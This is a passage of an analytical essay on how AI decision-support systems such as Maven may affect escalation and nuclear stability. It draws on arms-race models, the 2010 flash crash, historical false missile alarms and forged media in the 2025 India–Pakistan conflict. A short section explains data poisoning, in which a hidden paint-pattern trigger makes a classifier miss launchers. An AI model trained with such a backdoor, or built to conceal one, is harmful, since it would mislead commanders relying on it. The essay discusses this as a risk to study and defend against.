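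In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the department to make Maven a *program of record* by the end of September, meaning a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring rigorous testing, clear accountability and steadier funding, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year to widen access to Maven.

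Public evidence of what followed is patchy. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), people familiar with the work cautioned in August that the department had disclosed very little evidence that Maven's command functions were moving beyond fragmented deployments. In late November the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the programme. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) mentions an order to create a program of record but does not report that it was carried out, so it is unclear whether the department met its deadline. The office in charge had meanwhile been renamed the Super Intelligence Office after a presidential order about terminology, and the new name does not reflect a change in the technology.

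There is also a plan, not yet carried out, to make Maven the main screen for a much larger project that would link the sensors, weapons and commanders of every American military service with those of allies. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the project and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

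NATO has bought its own version of Maven. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the purchase took six months, one of the quickest in the alliance's history, and that NATO expected to be using the software in May 2025. In a war in Europe, allied commanders might therefore share the same picture of the battlefield, including any errors in it.

### China

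Chinese strategists write about "intelligentised warfare", in which AI helps to direct forces as well as guide weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power describes a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American network of sensors, command posts and weapons, then strike them with several services at once. This is an American reading of Chinese doctrine, and it describes the PLA's aims without establishing whether the PLA has working software.

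The PLA has a particular reason to want help with decisions. For about a decade its own newspapers have complained of the "five incapables": some officers cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make a decision, deploy their troops or handle surprises. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its commanders have learned these skills in combat. Software that assesses a situation and drafts a plan would be attractive to such an army, but the same officers might find it hard to tell when the software was wrong.

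Procurement records are more direct evidence. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have studied thousands of public PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024, which include requests for AI to combine sensor data and support commanders' decisions. A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but the supplier may have failed to deliver it, or the unit may have used it only for training. The most secret purchases do not appear in public tenders. These records therefore do not establish that China has a working equivalent of Maven, though some may infer it from them.

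The PLA follows American adoption of AI closely. In October 2026 its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published an analysis by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, available on 中国军网 as *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"). Zhang and Li take Feinberg's order as a sign that Maven has gone from an experimental tool to permanent infrastructure for joint command. They write that Maven can automatically identify command centres, air-defence positions, missile launch sites and groups of armoured vehicles, rank them as threats and generate plans.

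Zhang and Li sometimes credit Maven with more autonomy than American officials do. Citing unnamed foreign media, they write that Maven autonomously dispatched forces from a command platform at sea during the American raid on Venezuela, and that it automatically assessed damage and planned follow-up strikes in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Iran war, said in March that people always made the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. One newspaper article is not enough to show what China's leaders believe, but if they think American forces can find and strike targets with little human involvement, they may expect less warning of an attack and less restraint once one begins. Schelling's argument about reciprocal fear applies to what each side believes about the other's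 system, even if the belief is false.

Zhang and Li also write that Maven identifies targets much less accurately under heavy jamming, in cities, or when an enemy uses camouflage and decoys. They add that storing secret data centrally creates a security risk, and that the volume of Maven's output may overload commanders in intense fighting. They give no measurements, but Maven would face these conditions in a war with China.

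### Russia

Russia's defence ministry opened a National Defence Management Centre in Moscow in 2014 to gather information from across the armed forces for the General Staff, and the ministry created an AI department in 2022. These steps don't show how much Russian commanders rely on AI. Much of what outsiders hear about Russian command software comes from the ministry, state media and manufacturers, which all have reasons to exaggerate what it can do.

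The war in Ukraine has revealed more about Russian weapons than about Russian headquarters. Ukrainian specialists have taken apart captured drones and found processors that can run image-recognition software, but they cannot examine a program on a server in Moscow. The drones do not show whether Russia has a system that drafts options for its generals or little more than shared maps and video feeds. An American planner who assumes that the Russians decide slowly, or that they decide at machine speed, is guessing.

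### Nuclear command and control

American officials have long held that AI may sort data and support analysis for nuclear decisions but may not order a launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

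The word "informing" makes the posture review's promise broader than a ban on automated launch, but the promise would still allow an officer to brief the president from a summary written by a language model.

In practice, nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be the Pentagon's priority. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two American defence analysts, wrote in 2024 about the risks and benefits of AI in the nuclear chain of command. In June 2026, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, they judged that nuclear work was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some of it continues, including the use of AI to protect nuclear command systems against cyberattack. Scharre and Depp are well informed but, like everyone else outside government, they cannot see the classified programmes.

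Maven's role in nuclear command, if any, is unclear. Northern Command and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), whose duties include warning of a missile attack on the United States and Canada, told DefenseScoop that they wanted to use Maven more widely in homeland defense. They did not say whether this would include missile warning. Strategic Command referred questions about Maven to the Pentagon, which declined to comment. If every combatant command uses Maven, then Strategic Command does too, but it could be using the software only for supplies or for intelligence on conventional forces, and not to handle nuclear warnings or orders.

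Even less is public about AI in Chinese and Russian nuclear command. Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automated system, from the Soviet Union, but the system predates modern AI by decades.

### How conventional software affects nuclear decisions

A president who kept AI completely out of nuclear command could still base a nuclear decision on what Maven had shown about the conventional war. In the simple model of a leader's choice, that information goes into *D*, the expected loss from fighting on. Staff officers have to estimate *D* from the number of ships and aircraft left on each side, how fast the enemy is advancing and how long the ammunition will last. Stanley said that the war with Iran had shown the need for a clearer view of the Pentagon's munitions stocks, and Maven is expanding to provide it.

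Suppose the software undercounts the remaining missiles, so a leader puts the loss from fighting on at 50 when it should be 30. If the other numbers in the earlier example stay the same, the pre-emption threshold falls from 0.43 to 0.20. The leader would then strike first at a value of *p* less than half as high, even though every nuclear warning system had worked perfectly. A language model's error in assessing the enemy's intentions could also raise *p*.

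Conventional software also changes the course of the war. If faster targeting lets one side destroy an invasion fleet in days instead of weeks, the losing side's *D* actually rises, and diplomats have less time to arrange a settlement. Strikes on the missile sites and command centres that Zhang and Li list could also make the losing side fear for its nuclear forces, even if the attacker only meant to win the conventional battle.

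Better information could, however, restrain a leader. In the CSIS wargames, the American team that launched more than a thousand warheads had mistaken a normal first week for the beginning of defeat. A system that compared the team's losses with the expected ones might have prevented the launch. The software would need a sound forecast of how a war between the United States and China unfolds, but no such war has happened for it to learn from. Data from Iran and Venezuela can teach it to recognise launchers and ships, but not to predict how either side would recover after losing 270 aircraft in a week.

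## When responses come faster than leaders can decide

Software can cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes, but it does much less to shorten the time a government needs to decide what it wants. Ministers have to meet, question their intelligence chiefs, call allies and work out what the enemy wants. The fighting continues while they do this, so a decision based on the morning's situation may be out of date by evening.

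If leaders need 12 hours to deliberate and the enemy takes 6 hours to detect, decide and act, the leaders will face 2 enemy moves before they reach a decision. If the enemy cuts that cycle to 10 minutes, the leaders will face 72 moves in the same time.

The leaders could hold their forces back until they have decided, and absorb all 72 blows. They will more probably let commanders and software respond in the meantime, under rules written before the war. The enemy's sensors then detect each response, and the enemy's forces respond in turn. Before either government has decided, the two forces may have crossed thresholds that neither government discussed. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre describes this as a problem of command, because the leaders' own forces are acting faster than the leaders can.

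In the simple model of a leader's choice, speed matters mainly because it leaves too little time to correct a false estimate of *p*, the probability of attack. For the leader who counts defeat as a loss of 50, the pre-emption threshold is 0.20. A false alarm raises *p* to 0.35, but an hour of checking might bring it back to 0.10. If the enemy moves every ten minutes, it makes six more moves during that hour, and each may look like further evidence of an attack. Speed can also rule out the negotiated settlement that would have raised the threshold to 0.50. United Nations University warns that the usual openings for diplomacy disappear as the time between a forecast and the action based on it shrinks towards zero.

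The Cuban Missile Crisis shows why losing hours of deliberation can be dangerous. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American leaders considered many of their most dangerous options in the frantic first days and later dropped them. Leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear and need time to argue their way out of them.

A fast exchange does not have to escalate, however. Speed magnifies the trend whether attacks are getting heavier or lighter. If each enemy move is 5 per cent heavier than the last, the attacks are about 10 per cent heavier after 2 moves and 34 times as heavy after 72. If each move is 5 per cent lighter, the attacks fall to about 2.5 per cent of their original weight after 72 moves.

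### Richardson's model of mutual reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews along with its later uses, has two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

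Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of each country's own arms restrains it, an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances that would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

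The arms race levels off if *ab* > *kl* and grows without limit if *kl* > *ab*. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms. The first eventually responds by adding *k*/*a* units, and the second responds to those by adding *kl*/*ab* units. Each further round of additions changes by the same ratio, so the rounds shrink toward zero if *kl*/*ab* is below 1 and keep growing if it is above 1. The table shows two identical countries with restraint and grievance both set at 1.

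| Reaction strength (*k* = *l*) | Echo after one round trip (*kl*/*ab*) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Arms settle at a level of 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | Arms settle at a level of 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | Arms grow without limit, eventually doubling about every 7 units of time |

The model has described real arms races poorly. Richardson tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth he found as support. But as Smith points out, pressures inside each country could have produced the same growth even if neither alliance was reacting to the other. Later statistical work found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962, but the pattern broke down after 1997, around when both tested nuclear weapons. The model also doesn't include the decision to use force.

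Richardson wrote that his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". This assumption is a serious weakness in a theory of how governments behave over years, but it fits much better for automated forces that follow fixed rules while their governments are still deliberating.

### What automation changes in the model

When the equations are applied to a battle, *x* and *y* stand for the intensity of each side's attacks. If every response adds a fixed fraction of the enemy's current intensity, halving the cycle time doubles *k*, because responses come twice as often. Restraint may not speed up too, because in a war it comes from second thoughts, objections from allies, diplomacy and dwindling ammunition, and most of these take as long as before.

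Suppose restraint is 1 per day on each side and reaction is 0.5 per day, so that the exchange settles. If both sides cut their cycles to a third of their current length, reaction rises to 1.5 on each side, *kl* is 2.25 and the exchange escalates without limit. One side can cause this alone by cutting its cycle to less than a quarter. The other side could restore stability by reacting less. But if the first side became ten times faster, the second would have to weaken its reactions by more than 60 per cent, which means leaving many attacks unanswered.

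Automation would do less harm if it strengthened restraint too. For instance, software could limit how far each response may go. If restraint and reaction both became ten times stronger, the exchange would still settle, and sooner.

Delay can destabilize an arms race, an effect that most warnings about speed leave out. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) assume that each country reacts to past levels of arms. They prove that even when *ab* > *kl*, the race settles only if the delay is below a threshold, which is a third of the figure in earlier work. For two identical countries, the delay must be less than π/(2(*a* + *k*)), or about 25 hours if restraint (*a*) is 1 per day and reaction (*k*) is 0.5 per day. With longer delays, each side builds up against a threat that has already shrunk and relaxes as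 the threat returns, so the swings grow.

So slow reactions can also be dangerous. Quicker reporting could calm an exchange by giving each side more current information about the other, as long as quicker responses do not make reaction outweigh restraint. Faria and Martynyuk were writing about arms programmes rather than battles, and their result is a theorem without supporting data, but it is still a good reason to doubt that faster reactions are always more dangerous.

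### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have already had an episode in which automated systems reacted to each other faster than the people in charge could respond. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studies it using records of every trade in the market where it began, and quotes at length from the official report by the staffs of two American regulators.

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

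At first, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade at great speed and rarely hold anything for long. These firms could hold only a limited number of contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders were soon selling the contracts on, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but increased their own holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and the mutual fund's program sold faster when volume rose.

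The E-mini fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Automated traders that bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares had meanwhile spread the fall to the stock market. A few well-known shares sold for a penny. The Dow Jones average dropped about 600 points in five minutes and, at its lowest, was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 per cent.

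At that moment the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as it does automatically when a chain of waiting orders is about to push the price too far. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. The market then reopened with an auction. The price steadied and was nearly back to its earlier level by 3:08. Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

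No program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it, so testing each program alone in ordinary conditions might have revealed nothing wrong. People also contributed, starting with the mutual fund's decision to sell. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader with using fake orders to manipulate the market shortly before the crash.

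No one decided to halt trading either, because the exchange had set the rule in advance. The five-second pause was too short for people to work out what was going on, but long enough for buyers' orders to return. A regulatory advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well but could be too short if major news were moving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, American exchanges halted the whole stock market four times, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

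### From flash crash to "flash war"

An article in Defense One (2015) used the term "flash war" for a conflict in which autonomous weapons set off a similar feedback loop. It described the danger as greatest in cyberspace, where a program could trace an intrusion and strike back with no human involved. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton extend the analogy to decision-support systems in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. In their example, software detects Russian tanks crossing into NATO territory and proposes several responses, and a commander with only minutes to choose might approve one without checking it closely.

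The market analogy is weakest on the most important point, which is how to impose a pause. The exchange stopped every E-mini trader at the same instant, so stopping put no trader at a disadvantage. No authority can stop two armies that way. If one side pauses alone, the other can use the pause to attack, so a pause in war would need an agreement between enemies. Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognise this problem.

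Military action also needs physical movement. An order to sell takes effect almost at once, but ships or aircraft ordered to attack may have to travel for many hours. Suppose a force needs 6 hours to decide and 6 to move. Cutting the decision to one minute still leaves a cycle of about 6 hours. Leaders who deliberate for 12 hours would then face 2 enemy moves instead of 1, far fewer than the 72 they would face with ten-minute cycles. Cycles that short are possible only where weapons are already in range, as with missiles on either side of the Taiwan Strait, or where nothing has to travel far, as in jamming and cyberattacks. Missiles also run out, while a trading program can place and cancel orders at almost no cost.

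Losses in war are also harder to reverse than losses in a market. The E-mini recovered within half an hour, and exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades, but nobody can undo the sinking of an aircraft carrier. A few minutes of automated fighting could therefore commit two governments to a much larger war, even if they fought the rest of it at an ordinary pace.

Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describes a fictional flash war in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. Chinese software classifies the collision as a provocation and recommends sending drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's systems automatically deploy coastal missile batteries, each side's software classifies routine manoeuvres as preparations for an attack, and within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange. The opening is believable,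 but Johnson does not explain how it leads to a nuclear exchange or say who orders the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who need 12 hours to deliberate could do so four times in 48 hours, and Taiwan, China's only opponent in the story, has no nuclear weapons.

In the 2026 war with Iran, American drones hunted hidden Iranian missiles and drones, trying to destroy them before crews could fire. One military analysis called this cycle a "90-second war", a pace that fits 480 cycles into 12 hours. This went on for months without nuclear use, which suggests that fast tactical exchanges do not always escalate a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States was in no danger of a defeat that could threaten its government. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders will not hand nuclear decisions to machines in any case, because no leader would give up the most important decision of their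 life.

If that is right, a flash war between great powers would probably stay conventional while machines set the pace. The nuclear danger would come afterwards, when leaders discovered what had happened. They might find a fleet lost and mainland bases destroyed. Those losses would raise both *D*, the expected loss from fighting on, and *p* before the leaders had made any decision.

### Why neither side slows down alone

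If speed is this risky, both sides would gain by slowing down together. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, raised the difficulty when he asked how the United States should respond if its competitors automated fully and "the Terminators are able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Scharre calls this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to make itself safer makes the other less safe. The scores below are illustrative, with side A's first and higher numbers better.

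| | B keeps a human pace | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a human pace** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each score one point more by automating, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by keeping a human pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Smith names as the main alternative to Richardson's equations in the study of arms races. The score of 4, which a side gets by automating alone, is unlikely to last. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that rivals soon copy or counter any technological advantage.

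The usual argument for speed is the fear of scoring 1. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* warns that an adversary who removes people from the decision cycle will act faster than a force that waits for human decisions, though it limits the argument to cases where speed decides between attack and defence. An essay in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) examines whether adding people to machine-speed decision systems makes those systems worse. A promise to keep a human pace is also hard to check. Nobody can tell by looking at a missile battery whether a person must approve each launch, and its owner could change the setting once a war began.

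Different scores would lead to different choices. If a war between two automated forces were so dangerous that each side scored 0, a side facing an automated enemy would do better to keep a human pace and score 1. Each side would then be tempted to automate first so that the other would hold back. If a side that automated alone scored only 2, because a bad machine decision could start an unwanted war, neither side would want to automate as long as it trusted the other not to.

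Governments seem to see nuclear launch in this last way, which helps explain why Biden and Xi could agree to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Defending a ship against missiles is closer to the original table, since a crew that responds too slowly loses the ship. The pressure to automate is therefore strongest in conventional combat, where no comparable agreement exists.

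### When faster analysis gives leaders more time

The best counter-argument is that AI can give leaders more time to decide by speeding up their staff's work. Suppose a government has 6 hours to respond to an enemy move and its staff needs 4 hours to establish what happened, which leaves its leaders 2 hours to decide. If AI cuts the staff's work to 10 minutes, the leaders have 5 hours and 50 minutes.

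That holds only if the enemy still allows 6 hours. If the enemy has automated too, and the government now has 2 hours to respond, its leaders get 1 hour and 50 minutes to decide, slightly less than they had before anyone used AI. Leaders gain time only when AI saves more hours of analysis than the enemy takes away.

Leaders also gain no time to decide if commanders use the time AI saves for something else. A force that aims for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, as US Army leaders did with Maven, uses the saved time to carry out more strikes. To give leaders more time, it would have to finish its analysis early and then wait.

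Both conditions can hold in a crisis before fighting starts, or when an invasion fleet needs days to assemble and cross. They can also hold during a war if a government's forces can survive the next attack, because its leaders can then let a deadline pass without losing much. They are less likely to hold in a short-range missile exchange or for an army that is losing ground every hour, and least likely after a warning of nuclear attack, which leaves leaders only minutes to decide.

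The opponent also has a reason to speed up the fighting, since armed forces want speed partly so that they can act before the enemy can respond. This can be dangerous against a nuclear power, because leaders with no time to organise a defence also have no time to check a false alarm or accept a ceasefire.

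## Warning systems and false evidence of attack

Nuclear attacks are so rare that a warning of one is almost always false. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators, counts 147 conferences that warning officers held over 18 months to assess possible threats to North America. Officers convened a more senior conference four times, because of an old rocket body falling out of orbit, simulated data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty computer chip.

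AI could add to such alarms by misreading a sensor or by encountering conditions absent from its training data. An enemy could corrupt its data, and forged video or audio could mislead the people who rely on it. In the simple model of a leader's choice, all of these can raise *p*, the estimated probability of attack, by an amount that depends on how likely the leader already thought an attack was.

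### What an alarm proves

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and, when there is no attack, gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks. If *q* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance after it is

0.99*q* / (0.99*q* + 0.001(1 − *q*))

The table applies this to 10 million checks in peacetime and 10 million in a crisis.

| | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack before the alarm (*q*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
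| Attacks | 100 | 100,000 |
| Attacks detected | 99 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 91% |

A detector produces about as many false alarms in a crisis as at other times. An alarm is more believable in a crisis only because there are more real attacks to detect.

Ninety-one per cent is above every pre-emption threshold in the earlier table, including the 20 per cent at which a leader facing a terrible defeat would strike first. A signal that might be harmless in peacetime could therefore start a nuclear war if the same machine produced it in a crisis. Losing a war increases this danger because it both raises *q* and lowers the threshold.

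If *q* really is 1 in 100, the leader is right to believe the alarm. But nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear attack, and a frightened government may set *q* too high. If the true value is 1 in 10,000, the alarm has only a 9 per cent chance of being real, but a leader who assumes 1 in 100 still puts that chance at 91 per cent.

The detector may also make more mistakes in a crisis, when the enemy is moving launchers, holding exercises and jamming radars. If false alarms become ten times as common and *q* is 1 in 100, an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real. A leader who trusts the peacetime error rate will again think the chance is 91 per cent.

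### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The attack was a simulation for testing the computers that had reached the live displays. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that operators could not dismiss the display as nonsense because it looked just like an all-out attack.

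Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Jimmy Carter in a memo that sensor data had revealed the error. A White House aide, Odom (1979), passed the memo on in *NORAD False Alarm*. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and radars showed no submarine missiles. Officers noticed within a minute that the sensor data did not match the warning, and a conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although Carter was not on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

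Six minutes could have been all the time available. A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but one from a nearby submarine needed far less. A month earlier, a false report of a submarine missile launch off Oregon had left Odom wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", as the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts.

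A second detector can confirm an alarm or cast doubt on it, as the worked example shows. Suppose an alarm in a crisis has raised the chance of attack to 91 per cent. If a second detector with the same error rates shows nothing, the chance falls back to about 9 per cent. If it also gives an alarm, the chance rises above 99.9 per cent. Both results assume that the detectors' errors are independent. If a single program processes both feeds, its errors can appear in both, and the second alarm may add no evidence of an attack.

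On 3 June 1980 a chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing zeros with the digit 2 in messages from NORAD to other command posts. A display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Satellites and radars showed no attack, but 32 minutes passed before officers ended their last conference. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the alarm minute by minute and finds no reasonable explanation for its length. Three days later NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault, and the crews started their engines again.

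Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, came within a minute of calling the president during one of these alarms. An aide had told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. The National Security Archive dates the alarm to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) puts it in June 1980.

Hart and Goldwater conclude that the country was never close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people caught the machine's mistake. That is fair, but the mistake was easy to catch because the number of missiles shown changed at random and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. An AI system could make a more convincing mistake by showing every command post the same plausible attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* adds that a call to NORAD might not establish whether the attack was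 real if NORAD's own staff did not know how the software had produced the warning.

### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, a satellite warning system, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Oko reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, as Nazir and Imtiaz explain in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

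Petrov expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and no radar had confirmed the launches. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but the Soviet leadership needed much of that time to decide and send orders. Petrov reported a malfunction without being certain there was one.

Nazir and Imtiaz write that Soviet retaliation would otherwise have been almost certain. That is probably too strong, since Petrov had no authority to launch and the commanders above him could have waited for radar confirmation.

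Petrov's reasoning fits the base-rate calculation. The formula includes the probability of an alarm during a real attack, and Petrov in effect considered the probability of an alarm showing *five missiles*. If only one real attack in 1,000 would begin that way, and false alarms usually show a few missiles, then this alarm is about as likely without an attack as with one, and it should barely change the leader's estimate.

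That argument would have been useless in 1979, when the simulated attack looked exactly as a real one should. It would also be weaker today, because American officials are planning limited nuclear options, and in one of the CSIS wargames a China team fired just 19 low-yield weapons. An officer who saw five missiles now could not be so sure that a real attack would be larger.

### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

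An AI program learns to recognise something from many examples of it, such as thousands of pictures of cats. No warning system has ever observed a large nuclear attack, so developers have no real examples with which to train or test a program to recognise one.

AI warning systems have many examples of missile launches to learn from. Even in 1980, American satellites compared each new heat signal with signals from earlier Soviet launches. AI can learn to tell a missile from a forest fire, but what it learns from single test launches may not carry over to a war. The enemy might fire hundreds of conventional missiles, use decoys, or destroy some of the satellites that supply the AI's data. In unfamiliar conditions, a program can fail badly and still report high confidence.

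Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls this kind of mistake a robustness failure. It lists fast operation, complex systems and competitive pressure among the factors that make AI failures more likely, and a war between great powers would involve all three. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) warns that such malfunctions can lead states to miscalculate, and that misunderstanding a system's limits is itself a risk.

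The lack of examples also makes the detector's 99 per cent catch rate impossible to verify. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector catches at least 99 per cent of attacks, testers would need it to catch about 300 in a row. They can simulate 300 attacks, but the simulations will contain what their designers expect an enemy to do. A program could pass every test and then miss an attack by an enemy with a different plan, or mistake an unusual exercise for an attack because it resembles those in the training data.

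### Corrupted data and compromised systems

An enemy could cause errors on purpose. In *data poisoning*, an attacker slips false examples into the data from which a program learns. If the attacker adds pictures of missile launchers with a certain paint pattern, all labelled as lorries, the program may work well in every ordinary test but overlook any launcher with that paint. The Texas National Security Review describes TrojAI, an American research programme that tries to identify programs trained on poisoned data, but says the threat remains widespread.

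An attacker can also feed the program false signals once it is in use, without altering the program itself. This idea is older than modern AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former American arms-control official, describes a unit created by the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1982–83 that studied how to jam Soviet communications networks and inject signals into them.

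The obvious reason for a state to corrupt a rival's warning system is to hide an attack. Making the system report a false attack would be reckless for that state, since the rival might retaliate. But a third party might want that retaliation, and a clumsy attempt to blind the system could also accidentally set off a false alarm.

Discovering an intrusion can be dangerous even if the intruder has changed nothing. In a policy brief on AI and military decisions, CSET describes leaders who find during a crisis that someone has compromised one of their AI systems. They no longer know which of their forces will work or survive an attack. If war already seems close, that doubt could push them to escalate deliberately.

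In the simple model, the discovery could raise *p*, because an enemy preparing to attack would want to break into the warning system first. It could also raise *S*, the harm from a nuclear war that the opponent starts, because the leader now doubts that the country could retaliate after waiting. In the earlier example, the leader with secure forces had *D* = 50, *F* = 95 and *S* = 100, which gave a threshold of 0.90. If the discovery raises *S* to 140, the threshold falls to 0.50.

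But the leader might also doubt that a first strike would work. If *F*, the harm from a war the leader starts, rises to 135 as well, the threshold is 0.94, slightly higher than before. The discovery lowers the threshold only if the leader thinks the forces work now and may fail later. If the forces might already be damaged, the discovery is a reason to wait.

The staff could also be wrong about the intrusion. Ford expects states to use AI to detect attacks on their nuclear command systems, and warns that a false positive could lead a government to use its weapons for fear of losing them. These detectors also face the base-rate problem, because far more intrusions into military networks come from spies than from attackers about to launch a nuclear war, and the two kinds of intrusion may look alike early on.

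CSET's scenario has not happened, as far as anyone outside government knows, but it illustrates a problem with using AI to reduce uncertainty. Leaders who depend on the AI also become uncertain about the AI itself.

### Forged media in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

Forged media can mislead a government even if no one hacks its computers. The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best recent example, because both have nuclear weapons and fakes circulated widely on both sides. Some accounts of AI's role go beyond the evidence.

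The most successful confirmed fake was a video in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit losing two fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a real press conference from December 2024. A detection tool rated the audio 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) also concluded that the video was fake and noted that the lips did not match the words. Several Indian outlets, including the *Times of India*, reported the admission as real and later withdrew or rewrote their stories.

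AI fakes also favoured Pakistan. Soch Fact Check found that a video supposedly showing the loss of Indian Rafale jets was AI-generated. A false front page of the *Daily Telegraph* praised Pakistan's air force, although Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* says only that AI may have generated it.

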